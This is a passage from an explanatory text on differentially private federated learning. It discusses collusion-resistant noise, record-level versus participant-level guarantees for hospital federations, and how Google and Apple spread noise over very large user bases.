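The third row shows a serious problem for designs meant to stay secure when all but one participant collude. Multiparty encryption can give that guarantee for the messages without reducing accuracy. Extending it to the decrypted total makes the model nearly useless at $\varepsilon = 1$, so a federation has to decide how many colluders it expects.

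Participants can avoid the extra noise by adding noise that other participants drew and encrypted, so that nobody knows which shares to subtract. Alternatively, several servers can draw the noise jointly without any of them learning it, but this raised the time per training step from 0.25 to 3.1 seconds in the tests. *Secure and Efficient Federated Learning with Adaptive Differential Privacy* (Seyedi, Rahmati and Seyedi, 2026) adjusts the noise from round to round and combines it with verifiable homomorphic aggregation. It reports a better balance of privacy and accuracy than with fixed noise.

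### Objections to relying on it

Kerkouche and colleagues report that many companies are reluctant to use differential privacy, especially when only a few of them train together. That reluctance makes sense if the noise has to hide a whole participant. With 12 participants and the settings above, the noise in the average would be over 100 times the size of a typical weight's update. If the noise has to hide only one record, each hospital clips the gradient of every record separately, and the relative size of the noise depends on the number of records instead of the number of hospitals. With 12 hospitals using 1,000 records each in a round, the noise falls to about a seventh of the size of a typical weight's update.

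Protecting single records does little for the hospital itself or for patients with many records. A patient's guarantee weakens quickly as records add up, so ten records at $\varepsilon = 1$ give that patient $\varepsilon = 10$. The noise a hospital adds also does not hide that it treats an unusual number of overdoses, because that fact doesn't depend on any one record. Kerkouche and colleagues make the same point about companies, which want to protect everything their data reveals and not just individual entries. Of the 22 designs that Capano and colleagues surveyed, only 27% protect everything that one user contributes.

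Elkordy and colleagues suggest a compromise in which participants count the other updates as part of the noise and add only what is missing, which would preserve accuracy. But the results of Ngo and colleagues indicate that, in models with thousands of weights, the other updates provide so little protection in the worst case that participants would still have to add nearly all of the noise.

Very large federations can tolerate the added noise. Google trains word prediction for its phone keyboard on masked, noisy updates, and Apple uses secure aggregation with differential privacy to learn which kinds of places people often photograph. Both companies can spread the noise over far more participants than any group of hospitals has.
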